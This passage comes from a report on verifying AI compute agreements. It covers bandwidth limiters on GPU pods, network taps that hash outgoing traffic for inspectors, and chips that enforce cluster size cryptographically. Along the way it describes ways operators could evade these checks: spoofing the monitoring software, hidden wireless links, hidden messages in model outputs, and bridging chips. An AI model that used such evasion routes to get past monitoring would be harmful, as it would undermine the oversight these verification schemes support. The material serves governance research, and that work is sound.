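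Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the prototype "trivially spoofable" because the operator controls the computers that run the monitoring software. The operator must also attest that the software covers every link between servers, which is the hardest part of a topology record to prove. The tests did not include reinforcement learning, which might fit within the limit.

A physical device would be harder to fake. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes enforcing its limit of 1 Mbit/s for each pod of 128 H100s with a physical switch that selects either that speed or about 400 Gbit/s. Cameras and random inspections would confirm the switch's position.

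The limit of 1 Mbit/s, or 0.125 MB/s, is low enough to slow even training methods that exchange much less data than usual. The calculation behind it assumes that each exchange could become 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, which would reduce the bandwidth needed to train Llama 3.1 405B from 131 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s. Under the limit, that training would still be about 100 times slower.

The fast mode is a weak point because, at 400 Gbit/s, a pod could send a full set of Llama's gradients in 16 seconds. The proposal would allow this mode about once every 48 hours so that operators can load new models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a safer method, which is to send the new model first to a server that the inspectors trust, so that they can check it before it enters the pod. The older proposal also discusses putting each pod in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, because a hidden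 wireless link as fast as a 5G phone's connection could be enough for some distributed training.

If a law treated each limited pod as its own cluster, hall A would become about 469 clusters, each far below 10^20 operations per second. That would be reasonable for a hall that only runs finished models, but the limits would make the hall useless for large-scale training. A company that trains models in both halls could instead put a limiter on the links between them, but it would still have to show that no other link exists.

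#### Recording traffic

A limiter controls how much data crosses a boundary, while a *network tap* copies the traffic so that someone can check it later. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device for every link between a data center and the outside world. It would process outgoing data in four steps:

1. Overwrite the parts of each packet's address information that could carry a hidden message. The operator and the inspectors generate the replacement values together, so neither can choose them.
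2. Hold the packets briefly and release them on a fixed schedule, to limit hidden messages in their timing.
3. Calculate a hash of the contents.
4. Send only the hash to the inspectors, over a fiber that the operator can also monitor.

The operator stores the hashed data. Inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data and repeat the computation in a secure facility. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a similar combination of special-purpose hardware in data centers and a separate data center that both sides have verified.

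Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year of outgoing data from 100,000 accelerators generating text would require disks costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data center's cost. They deliberately assumed very inefficient packaging, about 200 bytes per token. The resulting traffic is 40 GB/s (320 Gbit/s), so answers to ordinary users could in principle exceed the 2024 proposal's cutoff without any joint training.

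Traffic records could help an owner show that a fast link between two halls carries only customer requests. They would be better evidence than traffic counters, because inspectors could check the content of the data as well as the amount.

The device is still only a design. Even with it, an operator could hide messages in small variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 busy accelerators could send up to 40 Mbit/s this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. That is about 1/500 of the 20 Gbit/s that the trillion-parameter job might need with DiLoCo, so joint training through this channel looks impractical for now. A more basic problem is that the design assumes no other path leaves the building, which separate physical monitoring would have to ensure.

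Taps inside the data center could add evidence but would cost more. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that optical taps on the internal network would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data center, compared with less than 0.01% for taps at the building's edge. A tap between racks also misses traffic that stays inside a rack. Connections within a rack are often copper, and copying their signal requires active equipment that would take at least a year to reach manufacturing. Links between halls are easier to tap because they usually use fiber, and a simple splitter can divert part of the light. Splitting weakens the signal, though, and engineers still have to establish which links can tolerate it.

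Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the groups Ulyssean and Amodo have built prototypes of parts of this technology with physical taps. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* discusses which parts of the traffic the device should hash, which affects whether an operator can reproduce the same hash later. Cankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum version of the wider system but are still finishing the technical papers.

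#### Verifiable cluster configuration

The chips could also enforce the boundary, and O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs for this. In a *fixed set*, the manufacturer or installer authorizes a group of chips to communicate at high speed only with each other, and the chips stop working if they detect unauthorized changes. With an *adjustable cap*, a regulator can raise or lower the number of chips that may connect. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data.

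Either design would largely avoid the problem of unlisted cables, because an extra fiber between two halls wouldn't help the operator if the chips couldn't decrypt data from the other side. The operator could then prove a cluster's size from the list of authorized chips, without showing officials the whole network.

Existing hardware supports only part of this. The H100 can encrypt traffic to its server's main processor, but O'Gara and colleagues expect chips would also need encryption hardware for NVLink. Chips fail often in large clusters, so a fixed set needs a secure way to accept replacements. An attacker might also route data through the server's main processor, or tamper with a few chips and use them as a bridge between groups. O'Gara and colleagues based their report on a 2024 workshop and credit the idea of a fixed set to earlier work by Kulp and others. They leave open whether the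 chips, the switches or the management software should enforce the limit.
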